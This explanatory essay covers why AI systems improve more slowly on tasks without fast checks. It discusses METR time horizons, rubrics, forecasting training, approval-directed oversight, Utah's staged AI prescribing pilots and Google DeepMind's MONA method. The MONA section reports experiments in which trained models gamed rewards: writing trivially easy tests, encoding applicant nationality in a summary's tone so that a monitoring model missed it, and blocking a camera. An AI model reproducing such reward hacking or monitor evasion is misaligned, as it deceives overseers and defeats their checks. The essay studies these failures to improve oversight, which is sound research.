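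AI systems improve slowly at some tasks that are easy to check. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning programs for unusual problems and a computer scores the results. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused on this kind of test, though it also had too little early data to be sure. In 2025, METR estimated that the tasks AI systems could do by looking at a computer screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those they could do in software, partly because the systems misread what was on the screen. A program can often check whether an agent filled in a form correctly, but that check does little to help an agent that can't see the form's boxes.

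A fast check therefore seems to make training possible but doesn't guarantee that it will work. Wei's claim is more useful for predicting where large gains are likely than for predicting how soon each will come.

### METR's update of November 2026

METR tracks progress by how long a task takes a skilled person. For each model, it estimates how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. In its simplest form, the curve is

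P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time a person needs, β controls how steeply success falls, and h is the model's *time horizon*, the length at which it succeeds half the time. If h is eight hours and β is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of two-hour tasks. The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks. A model with a horizon of eight hours may finish such a task in minutes.

On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon, the length of tasks models can finish measured by how long they take a person, now doubles about every 3.6 months, or tenfold each year. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

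The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. Most of the human times in the new set of tasks are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in these times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but an error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3. A horizon of 40 hours could therefore be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test.

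Equal multiples of task length may also represent unequal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

METR's update also included tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers considered none of the designs useful. But METR also rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". These findings can both be true if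 the bar marks a competent attempt and METR would need something better before using a design in its own work. Faisal's article repeats both findings, but its summary says no model cleared the bar, which contradicts METR's rating.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had used a similar test in September to evaluate Opus 5.5, with a dataset of conceptual arguments that people had rated. Such ratings allow a quick check on questions that have no answer key. But a model with better judgment than the raters would lose points wherever it disagreed with them. This is unlikely to matter much while models score below people, but it will matter more as they improve.

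In June, METR (2026) found the same contrast within a single model. Claude Mythos 5, tested on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, solved some that no public model had solved before. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. Training in a field with a fast checker gives a model less practice at choosing a measure of success, because someone has already chosen it.

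### Tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate

Benchmark designers prefer tasks that a program can score. The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) come from ordinary work instead, the tasks that the company's researchers hand to coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share that agents completed without human help:

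| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise does not measure only the models' improvement. If researchers delegate harder work as they come to trust the agents, the figures understate that improvement.

The October figures are well below what a reader might expect from METR's chart. If the two bands stand for tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, a curve like METR's through both points gives a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours, compared with a working week on METR's tasks. The same curve reaches 80% success only for tasks of about 16 minutes. In Naam (2026), *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Faisal gives the same estimate of 16 minutes for OpenAI, and nine minutes for Google. Naam calculates that horizons extrapolated from METR's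 chart for similar models are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam also argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to score them.

The gap is real, but a multiple of 33 probably exaggerates the difference in ability. Some delegated tasks may be impossible for anyone to finish without asking a question, because the instructions are unclear or the agent lacks access to something. If 15% of the tasks are like this, the agents' success rates on the rest are 54% and 41%, and their 80% horizon is about 34 minutes, twice as long as when all the delegated tasks are counted. An 80% horizon is especially sensitive to impossible tasks because even a few of them account for much of the 20% failure rate it allows. Naam also discusses this objection.

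Success also varied with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents completed 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) counts the other 75% as failures, although these would include tasks where the agent needed just one hint from a colleague.

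These two rates fit Wei's claim poorly. A computer can test whether such code gives the right output and how fast it runs, while deciding whether a training run is going wrong often takes some judgment. The coding tasks may be harder, or may depend on knowledge of OpenAI's systems that the agents lack. Ease of checking is one of several influences on success, and it was not the strongest in this comparison.

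### Choosing which experiments to run

Researchers often call the ability to pick promising experiments "taste", and many expect AI systems to acquire it late. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested it on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model or person being tested designed the experiments and drew conclusions from them, but the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone, so programming skill didn't affect the comparison.

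Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared each model with the best human attempt on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing, so it needed about 43% as much for the same progress. This is a demanding comparison, since the best of several attempts partly reflects luck. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, slightly faster than METR's time horizons.

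This result makes it hard to argue that AI systems are incapable of judgment. But a computer could run every experiment in TasteVal and measure the outcome quickly, so a developer could train a model on many similar tasks. A model could also correct a poor first choice after seeing the result. METR's researchers, by contrast, had to read each proposed evaluation and decide whether they would use it. Finding out whether an evaluation predicts how a system behaves after release takes even longer.

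The same caution applies to the strongest public models. METR (2026) calls Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". METR bases this judgment mainly on a version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where a clock and a test of the finished model determine the result.

### Do the gains carry over?

Researchers disagree about how much training on checkable tasks improves performance on other tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord expects performance to level off lower on tasks that nobody can check than on checkable ones. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks, even though they expect AI to keep improving quickly.

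One reason to expect limited transfer is that each check provides little information, as Ord argued in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). A pass or failure carries at most one bit, even if the model wrote thousands of words. For a task the model solves 1% of the time, the average is only 0.08 bits. Training to predict text provides some information with every word, on every subject people write about, so it may improve a broader set of skills than training on checks does.

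Experiments suggest that some gains spread to other fields. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 20 models with extra training in reasoning and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not improved much elsewhere. The researchers then trained one model on mathematics alone in two ways. Training it to copy worked solutions often made it worse at other tasks, while rewarding it for its own answers produced gains that carried over well to other fields. Habits such as breaking a problem into parts and looking for mistakes are useful in most subjects. However, the tests in the other fields also had answers that a marker could check, so the results are weaker evidence about tasks such as choosing a research direction or drafting a constitution.

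Others suspect that the gap comes partly from the scoring. Suppose an evaluation is useful only if all ten of its design decisions are sound. The table shows how often a model would succeed as it improved steadily at each decision.

| Decisions the model gets right | Designs with no mistakes |
|---|---|
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

The model seems to have improved more between the first two rows than the right-hand column alone suggests. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) showed in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that apparently sudden jumps in language models' abilities often became gradual when they gave partial credit. METR's ratings of evaluation designs look similar. Models produced no useful designs at either the start or the end of a year, but their ratings on METR's graded scale rose from clearly below the bar to slightly above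 it.

Partial credit can also overstate a model's ability, since METR cannot use a design with nine good decisions and one fatal mistake. But it is the better indicator of whether models are likely to produce useful designs soon.

The evidence so far suggests that AI systems are improving at both kinds of task but are further behind on the ones without a fast check. It is still unclear whether they will level off at a lower score on those tasks, because a system that is a year behind can have the same score today as one that has stopped improving. Telling them apart takes repeated measurements on the same open-ended tasks, and METR has only a few such measurements. "Hard-to-verify or judgment-laden tasks are much harder to study," METR's Matt Putz told *MIT Technology Review*, as Faisal reports. Newsroom America quotes Kapoor as saying that the result did not surprise him and that much more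 work is needed, but quotes no forecast from him about how the gap will develop.

### Rubrics written by experts

Developers who lack a fast check can try to build a substitute, such as a rubric. A rubric lists specific things that a good answer should or should not contain, each worth a number of points. For *HealthBench* (Arora and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI had 262 doctors write 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations about health. A language model decides which criteria each answer meets.

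Suppose someone writes to a chatbot about sudden chest pain. The rubric might give 10 points for telling them to call an ambulance, 5 for asking about other symptoms, and −8 for suggesting that they wait until morning. An answer that tells them to call an ambulance but doesn't ask about other symptoms scores 10 of 15 possible points, or 67%. If it also suggests waiting until morning, it scores 2 of 15, or 13%.

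The score can then serve as the reward rᵢ in training. Partial credit helps because eight imperfect answers will usually get different scores, and the model can learn from the differences. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal and colleagues, 2025) trained models this way on medicine and science, using rubrics that an AI system wrote with the help of reference answers. On HealthBench, the best version scored up to about 30% higher than a model trained on a single overall rating from an AI judge. Deciding whether an answer mentions an ambulance is easier than deciding how good it is, so the rubric rewards probably contained fewer errors.

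Training on a rubric still has the weaknesses of training on any imperfect checker. A model may learn to mention everything that might earn points, and the language model grading it may have blind spots. A developer can reduce both problems by adding penalties and checking samples by hand.

The experts may also be wrong, which is harder to fix. A rubric measures whether an answer matches what doctors believe, not whether it improves the patient's health. Heart specialists writing a rubric in 1986 might well have rewarded suppressing extra heartbeats after a heart attack. A model trained on that rubric would have raised its score by learning to recommend encainide, which was later found to increase deaths among these patients. In policy and strategy, where experts disagree and rarely see the results of their advice, a rubric would be an even weaker substitute for measuring outcomes.

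### Rewards from events that have already happened

A developer can avoid waiting for outcomes by using old questions whose answers are now known. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trains a forecasting model this way. Each question is about what happened after a chosen past date, such as whether a company would complete a merger by June. The model receives only information from before that date and gives a probability, which the training program can score immediately against the known outcome.

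The score has to reward honest probabilities. Under the Brier score, if an event's true probability is q and the model answers p, the expected penalty is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term does not depend on the answer, so the model does best by answering p = q. A simple reward for being on the right side of 50% would not work as well, because answers of 51% and 99% would get the same reward.

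A single outcome is very noisy evidence of whether a forecast, a merger or a military decision was good. Unlike a general or a board of directors, a developer can average over thousands of questions. Turtel and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, which improved its Brier score by 27% and halved the average gap between its stated probabilities and how often the events happened. The trained model also beat a Qwen model seven times its size on the researchers' own questions and on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus.

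The method works only if the model has not been trained on the answers. If its original training text included news from after the chosen date, its score may reflect recall instead of forecasting skill. Developers therefore have to use events from after that text ends, which usually means the last year or two. Events from the same months also share causes, so a thousand questions about one election season provide less information than a thousand unrelated questions would.

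AI systems have improved quickly at short-range forecasting. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported results from ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with people on questions whose outcomes are not yet known. Superforecasters had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081 (lower is better), and the best model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. The models' scores were improving by about 0.016 a year, and the institute projected that they would match superforecasters' scores around November 2026.

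A specialised system matched the superforecasters on ForecastBench sooner, by November 2025. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes how it searches the news, makes several forecasts of the same event, reconciles them and corrects for a tendency to be too cautious. On a harder set of questions from busy prediction markets, where people bet on events, the system was less accurate than the market price. A weighted average of the two was more accurate than the market price alone, so the system's forecasts contained information that the price did not reflect.

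All these scores come from questions that resolved within months. To use the same method for forty-year forecasts, a developer would need a model trained on no text written after 1986, along with thousands of questions about the decades since. The model would then learn from how the pension reforms of the 1980s turned out under the interest rates and governments that happened to follow them.

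## What an overseer can approve before the outcome is known

A pension reform's results can take forty years to appear, so an overseer who waits for them before approving the reform has in effect rejected it. Approval-directed AI avoids the wait by relying on the overseer's judgment of an option instead of its outcome.

### How an AI system could outdo its overseer

Christiano set out the idea in a 2014 essay, which appears on Arbital, a website for explanatory articles, as *Approval directed agents*. In the essay, an AI system called Arthur chooses actions by predicting how a person called Hugh would rate them. Arthur takes only actions that look good to both of them, so the less able of the two limits the quality of the decisions.

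Hugh may still gain a great deal, because he may recognise a good plan that he wouldn't have thought of himself. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is excellent and Hugh always recognises an excellent plan. If he thinks of ten plans himself, he has a 1% chance of finding an excellent one. If Arthur considers 10,000 plans and predicts Hugh's ratings correctly, the chance is over 99.99%.

Christiano adds that Hugh's ratings are hypothetical, so Arthur can predict what Hugh would say if he had a very long time, many assistants, powerful computers or the benefit of hindsight. Hugh can also rate small decisions, such as which lines of play Arthur explores in chess. Many sensible choices of that kind could add up to better chess than Hugh can play. Arthur could then help Hugh oversee a more powerful successor.

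The argument depends on Hugh reliably recognising a good option, with whatever help he has. He can do this in formal mathematics, once someone has confirmed that the formal statement is the intended one, and in games, where a computer can play a move out many times. In software, he can do it as far as the tests are good. Laboratory tests can show that a molecule binds to its target, but only trials can show whether it helps patients. In social policy and strategy, often nobody can recognise the best option when it is proposed. Hypothetical hindsight doesn't solve this, because to predict what Hugh would say about the pension bill in 2060, Arthur has to predict how the bill will turn out.

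Hugh's ratings also have to reflect how bad each mistake would be. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh would instead give −1,000 for driving onto a bridge that collapses and −1 for an unnecessary detour, crossing has an expected rating of −10 and the detour about −1, so Arthur takes the detour.

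### Is checking easier than generating?

Christiano has argued that checking a solution is generally easier than producing one, which would make it practical to delegate difficult work to AI systems. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth traces most of his disagreements with Christiano about AI to this claim.

Wentworth draws some of his evidence from the things in his house. He believes that if he researched his refrigerator, keyboard or carpet in depth, he would usually find faults that make his life worse and he would have paid to avoid. Buyers don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix such faults. He expects people who delegate alignment research to AI systems to have the same problem.

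An overseer can more easily judge whether an option improves on the current arrangement than whether it is the best one. For example, it is easy to check that a refrigerator keeps food cold, but hard to check that no better one was available for the price. One reader said that a buyer only needs something that makes life better, and that learning more about a popular product usually reveals clever features.

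Sometimes even the result doesn't show whose work was faulty. Wentworth imagines 100 workers who each make one part of an expensive product that fails if any part is faulty. If each worker gets the part right 99% of the time, the product works only 37% of the time. When it fails, the chance that a particular worker's part was faulty rises from 1% to just 1.6%.

Wentworth also gives a counterexample from computing. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a word and ends, but no general method can determine whether any given program will stop. For example, a program could search for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic and stop when it finds one. Checking whether that program stops requires settling whether the axioms are consistent.

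Christiano answered that the customer can send such a program back and ask for one that obviously stops. Someone who orders a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one of 6.0000001 inches doesn't need a precise instrument to judge it, because they can ask for a taller pile.

Wentworth replied that this fails if the supplier is trying to deceive the customer, because the supplier can look for a program that seems to the customer to obviously stop but doesn't. He also thought that everyday experience makes checking seem easier than it is. People mostly outsource work that is easy to check, since that is the work they can profitably outsource, so they rarely encounter work that is hard to check.

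Christiano thought other AI systems could help overseers detect deception. Finding a security hole in a program is hard, but confirming one is usually easy once somebody has pointed it out. A critic objected that confirming and fixing one hole after another never shows that none remain. Wentworth added that if there were flaws people could not recognise even when shown them, they would rarely notice examples, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that no such flaws exist.

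Christiano's remedy, in which the overseer refuses everything unclear, works well when an option is hard to check because it is complicated or badly explained. The overseer loses some good options but avoids many bad ones. The remedy helps much less with the pension bill, whose effects would be just as uncertain if every clause were in plain language.

### Noticing bad work in time

A 2025 essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on automating alignment research led to a related argument about whether people eventually notice bad work. Carlsmith found some comfort in the fact that work is hard to evaluate in many fields, because the same difficulty would slow research that makes AI more capable, and companies would have strong commercial reasons to solve it.

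One critic replied that most bad work becomes apparent on its own. Code written to cheat on its tests doesn't work for its users, and a company with a poor head of marketing eventually notices a lack of new customers. The critic imagined an owner who gives an AI system $100,000 and promises it a reward if it makes a billion dollars. The owner would wait a year before giving the reward and check in the meantime for law-breaking, but would not need to understand the system's business plan. On this view, companies could automate much of the economy without learning to evaluate difficult work. Alignment research would remain one of the exceptions, along with fields like bridge design, where failure comes late and is catastrophic.

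Carlsmith had already pointed out that outcomes like these are hard to train on because they are slow and scarce. The critic answered that people reached the Moon without training on earlier Moon landings. That is a good reason to think a capable system can carry out a long project it has never practised, but a weaker reason to approve the project in advance, since NASA flew several crewed Apollo missions before the first landing, including one that rehearsed everything except the final descent.

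Finding out later that a choice was bad is enough if the overseer can bear the loss and tell what caused it. A company can replace its head of marketing after a bad year, but if a country discovers in 2060 that its pensioners are poor, they can't go back and save more over the previous forty years.

### Why a wide search can favour options that merely look good

An overseer's rating reflects both an option's real merit and the overseer's mistakes about it. When an overseer compares ten pension plans, the one with the highest rating may well be the best. But among a million plans, some will match the overseer's misconceptions almost perfectly. If the overseer is too optimistic about returns on savings, for example, the top-rated plans will tend to be those that depend most on high returns.

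Searching through more plans may then turn up plans that the overseer overrates by a wider margin instead of plans that are better, especially if the plans differ little in merit and the overseer's mistakes are large. Even an honest system that reports the highest-rated plan will favour plans the overseer overrates.

In a field with fast checks, the overseer can test the hundred highest-rated options, discard those that fail and learn from the failures. If outcomes come late, the overseer has to commit to one of them without that test, and may repeat the same mistake for decades before the results show it.

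Christiano suggests that Arthur should also choose its internal steps by asking what Hugh would approve of. Arthur would then have no reason to search for errors in Hugh's ratings, because Hugh would not approve of the search. This could prevent deliberate exploitation, but comparing a million plans in the ordinary way would still favour those that Hugh mistakenly rates too highly. Under another proposal, quantilization, the system picks at random from, say, the top-rated 1% of ordinary plans. This makes an extreme error less likely but gives up some of the best plans.

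### Pilots

Christiano describes an AI system that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics that nobody can follow. The overseer can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse it and perhaps lose a whole class of good designs. The overseer can often approve something smaller instead.

A pilot tries the option on a few people or in one place. It costs money and, if the option is good, delays the benefit for everyone else. It shows only the effects that appear during the trial and at its small scale. A city that tests a new bus route for six months can count passengers, but not the people who would move house if they expected the route to be permanent.

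The people who join a pilot may also differ from those who would use the option later. If volunteers for a pilot of the new savings accounts are already careful savers, their results will be too favourable. Choosing participants at random from the whole workforce avoids this, but an overseer may not have the authority to do it.

### Utah's staged acne pilot

An overseer can also widen permission in stages as evidence accumulates. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah of an AI system that issues first prescriptions for acne. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system serves only adults, chooses from preapproved skin treatments and doesn't cover severe acne. These limits make a serious mistake less likely from the start.

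ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) lists the conditions for moving to the next stage: at least 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight.

| Stage | Review by physicians | What it could reveal | What it could easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|
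| First 100 patients | Before each prescription goes out | Whether physicians agree with the choice, and any frequent harm | Whether the acne clears, and serious harms that affect fewer than 3% of patients |
| Next 500 or so | Every case, after the prescription | Common side effects and early improvement | Serious harms that affect fewer than 0.6% |
| Later patients | A sample of cases | Rarer side effects, if patients report them | Mistakes that neither patients nor reviewers notice |

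The percentages come from the 3/n rule used for software tests. Accounts of the reviews differ slightly. ASCO AI in Oncology describes weekly reviews of a sample in the last stage, while ABC News reports a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a clinician.

The 95% threshold is a fairly rough filter with 100 patients. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's earlier recommendations. If the true agreement rate is exactly 96% and each patient gets one prescription, the system has about a 20% chance of missing the threshold. A system with a true agreement rate of 90% has about a 6% chance of passing.

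Agreement also covers only part of what the state cares about. Acne creams often take two or three months to work, so four weeks is too short to judge the benefit. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that patients have weekly check-ins, so later stages can follow the first patients for longer. But acne often comes and goes, so without a comparison group, an improvement after three months won't show whether patients did better than they would have with a dermatologist or an over-the-counter cream. And if the preapproved list includes antibiotics, any increase in bacterial resistance could take years to appear.

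Evidence of benefit can arrive slowly, as it has in an earlier Utah pilot in which the company Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions. After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But it also had no robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later stages. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter raising concerns about the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

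Doctronic's figures also show how much agreement depends on the reviewer. ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the renewal decisions at first and 97% after a second physician's review. Only the second figure would meet the acne pilot's threshold. The reviewers worked with Doctronic, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the state has begun an independent review.

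Staging takes up physicians' time and delays wider access. If Nolla updates its system between stages, some of the earlier evidence will be about a version that patients no longer use. A threshold based on agreement with physicians also holds back a system whose disagreements with them are correct.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also limits the state's risk by allowing Nolla to offer only the services in its proposal and preventing it from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm. An overseer can also give wider permission where the evidence is stronger. England's health service is using an AI system called DERM to check skin lesions while gathering more evidence. Patients with black or brown skin get an additional human review because DERM's performance is less certain for them, according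 to NICE's *AI skin cancer detection system gets green light for conditional NHS use*.

### Reversible steps

A patient can stop using an acne cream, so a wrong prescription usually does limited damage. An overseer can prefer options that can be stopped before they do much damage, even when nobody can predict their results well.

Suppose a policy has a 60% chance of gaining $10 billion and a 40% chance of losing $20 billion. Its expected value is −$2 billion, so the overseer should refuse it. If the overseer can always recognise a bad result after a year and reverse the policy at a total loss of $4 billion, the expected value becomes 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 4 = $4.4 billion. If the overseer can recognise only half of the bad results by then, the expected value falls to $1.2 billion, and if it can recognise none of them, the expected value is again −$2 billion.

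The right to reverse a decision is therefore least useful in slow fields, where harm appears late and an overseer would most like to have that right. It can also make the option less effective. For example, workers who expect the next government to abolish the new savings accounts may put little money into them. And a policy can become harder to reverse as people plan around it and companies earn money from it.

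### Early predictions

The overseer can also ask whoever proposes an option to predict what will happen in its first year. This takes very little effort, but a prediction is useful only if it is more likely to come true if the option is good than if it is bad.

Suppose the academy thinks the pension bill is equally likely to be good or bad, and the sponsors predict that fewer than 10% of workers will leave the new accounts in the first year. If that prediction would come true 90% of the time with a good reform and 80% of the time with a bad one, a correct prediction raises the probability that the reform is good from 50% to only 53%. A wrong prediction lowers it to 33%. A prediction that would come true 70% of the time with a good reform and 30% of the time with a bad one would, if correct, raise the probability from 50% to 70%.

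The academy should therefore choose the questions itself, or ask the bill's opponents to choose some, because the sponsors have a reason to pick predictions that will probably come true anyway. Estimating the 70% and 30% also takes judgment, and nobody can check those estimates quickly. Like any surrogate, an early result can mislead, since workers may save more for a year and then stop.

### Approving each step of the reasoning

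An overseer can examine the steps that led to a plan instead of judging the plan as a whole. For example, an economist may be unable to tell whether a pension bill is good but still notice that one step counts the same savings twice.

Judging a plan step by step takes much more work, and small errors add up. If a plan has 50 steps and the overseer judges each one correctly 99% of the time, the chance of judging all 50 correctly is about 61%, assuming the errors are independent. The overseer may also reject a sound step because it is unfamiliar. Steps that look reasonable separately can also combine into something the overseer would refuse.

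Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned approval of single steps into a training method at Google DeepMind. In ordinary training by trial and error, a system learns to choose the action at step i that maximises the expected total reward up to the last step, T:

rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T.

An early action can therefore earn credit for making a later trick possible. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It trains the system to maximise only

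rᵢ + fᵢ,

where fᵢ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The system can still learn long plans, but only through steps that look promising to the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods on three tasks, using the same rewards for both:

| Task | Result of ordinary training | Result of MONA |
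|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a programming problem, then code that passes them | Very easy tests, and code that did badly on better tests | Lower measured reward but better code |
| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it | Decisions that depended on nationality | About the best score possible without using nationality |
| Push one block into a hole while a camera watches | One block in front of the camera, then both in the hole for extra reward | One block in the hole |

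In the loan task, the applicant's cash flow indicated the right decision 70% of the time, while nationality indicated it every time. The ordinarily trained model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and those of an otherwise identical English teacher critically, without mentioning nationality. A second model that checked the summaries for mentions of nationality did not catch this.

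These are small demonstrations. The programming and loan tasks had only two steps each, and the researchers designed all three tasks so that a trick would be rewarded. They also told the programming model to write incorrect solutions at first, so that training would have something to improve.

MONA does not prevent tricks that take a single step, such as writing the expected test answers into the code. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. For a very capable system, that step might be very small.

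Basing approval on outcomes can bring the problem back. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers rated each summary by how well a fixed copy of the model made the decision using it. The model being trained again learned to signal nationality through tone. Asking outside forecasters could have a similar effect. If they noticed the hidden signal, they would correctly predict a high score, and the overseer might reward the trick without understanding it.

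Approval that doesn't depend on outcomes is convenient in fields where outcomes come late, because the overseer can give it immediately. But the overseer's misconceptions then become part of the training, just as experts' mistakes in a rubric do.

MONA also gives up some performance. The reward it lost in the loan and camera tasks came from tricks that nobody wanted, but in Go it would also lose good moves. Farquhar and colleagues think AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because people did not foresee its value. They don't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes they thought did limited harm and could still be detected.

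As a compromise, a developer can let the system learn from rewards a few steps ahead and use approval for anything later. In the camera task, looking further ahead helped when the approval was noisy, but looking too far ahead brought back the trick of blocking the camera.
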